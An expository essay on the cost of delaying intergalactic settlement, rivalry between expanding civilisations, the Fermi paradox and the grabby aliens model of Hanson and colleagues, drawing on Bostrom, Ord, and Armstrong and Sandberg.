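Every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that this loss is extremely large in absolute terms, because those galaxies could have supported vast numbers of happy lives. But he concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should try to make technological development safe rather than fast, because a catastrophe could destroy the whole future, of which a delay loses only a little. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that people often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failing to expand, although he meant the loss from expanding late.

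Ord estimates that the reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or roughly one part in five billion of its volume.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

A delay of 300 years would therefore put about 900 of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach. If those three centuries raised the chance of successful expansion by a millionth of its present value, the expected gain would be more than ten times the loss. A 1% improvement would justify waiting 50 million years. These comparisons assume that the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies settled. Someone who thought the first few thousand galaxies mattered most would have even less reason to hurry.

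The same few centuries could determine who expands. If two groups launch equally fast probes a century apart, the first group reaches every galaxy a century earlier and could use that time to build a Dyson swarm and defend it. However, faster probes can make up for a later launch. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed would overtake probes launched 300 years earlier at 80% of light speed within about 1,250 light years, long before either reached another galaxy.

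Armstrong and Sandberg expect rivalry to be one of the main motives for expansion. A group that had no use for distant galaxies might still occupy them to keep others out, or to prevent its own dissidents from escaping. They argue that a civilisation would need remarkable agreement to hold back, because a single determined group could launch probes on its own.

Competition could also waste much of the resources that settlers compete for. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that probes which gathered material and copied themselves in flight could leave 10,000 years after Armstrong and Sandberg's inert probes and still beat them. An inert probe has to stop at one star and spread across the galaxy from there, while a swarm of active probes could arrive everywhere in the galaxy at once. The post predicts that active probes would burn a large share of the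 universe's resources as fuel to stay ahead of one another.

One reader replied that a probe must accelerate any material it collects to its own speed before using it, which takes a great deal of energy and would slow the probe down. This is a strong objection to frequent refuelling, though the post's author thinks a few stops on a long journey might still be worthwhile. The post also assumes that anything physically possible can be achieved with enough research.

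### What an empty sky suggests

If settling other galaxies is this easy, another civilisation should have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign of any. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, or nearly every civilisation destroys itself or stays at home. The technological ceiling may also be lower than they assume, so that no machine can survive such a journey or build an industry at the end of it. The absence of visible probes is therefore some evidence that settling other galaxies isn't feasible, but the rarity of intelligent life would explain it equally well.

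In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to infer from the absence of visible aliens how fast civilisations expand. In their model, some civilisations become "grabby". These all spread in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet each other. New civilisations like ours cannot arise inside those regions.

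One of the model's three unknowns is the number of hard steps, the very unlikely stages that life must pass through before it becomes advanced. With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by a given time rises with the *n*th power of that time. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate, based on the history of life on Earth. The second unknown is how often grabby civilisations appear, which the team estimates by treating humanity's date of origin as typical of such civilisations, even though humanity may never become one.

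The third is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the fact that we see no altered regions in the sky. If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, we can see it for a billion years before it arrives, but at 99% we can see it for only about 10 million. In the model, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, so if they were slow we should probably see some of them. If they are fast, nearly all those close enough to see would have got here already and prevented us from appearing. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence very poorly, and conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

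This supports fast interstellar travel only indirectly, and only if such civilisations exist. Hanson and colleagues argue that they do because humanity seems to have appeared very early in the history of the universe. Stars much smaller than the Sun will shine for trillions of years, and the hard-steps rule makes life far more likely to arise late. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, life like ours could only appear early, which would explain our timing. This argument fails if we are not early. According to Hanson and colleagues, that would require both only a few hard steps and a strict limit on how long planets stay habitable, which would rule out planets around small, long-lived stars.

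The speed estimate also assumes that we would notice an altered region. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers to have recognised, in which case we cannot infer the speed from present data. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could settle the universe discreetly with only slightly more effort. Kent (2011) suggests in *Too Damned Quiet?* that it might have a strong motive to do so if conspicuous species tend to get wiped out.

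Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants to meet another one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, even the largest such territory would fill well under 1% of the volume that probes at 99% of light speed could reach in an empty universe. A year's delay would then let neighbouring civilisations advance by a fraction of a light year, reducing humanity's final territory by a few parts in a billion.
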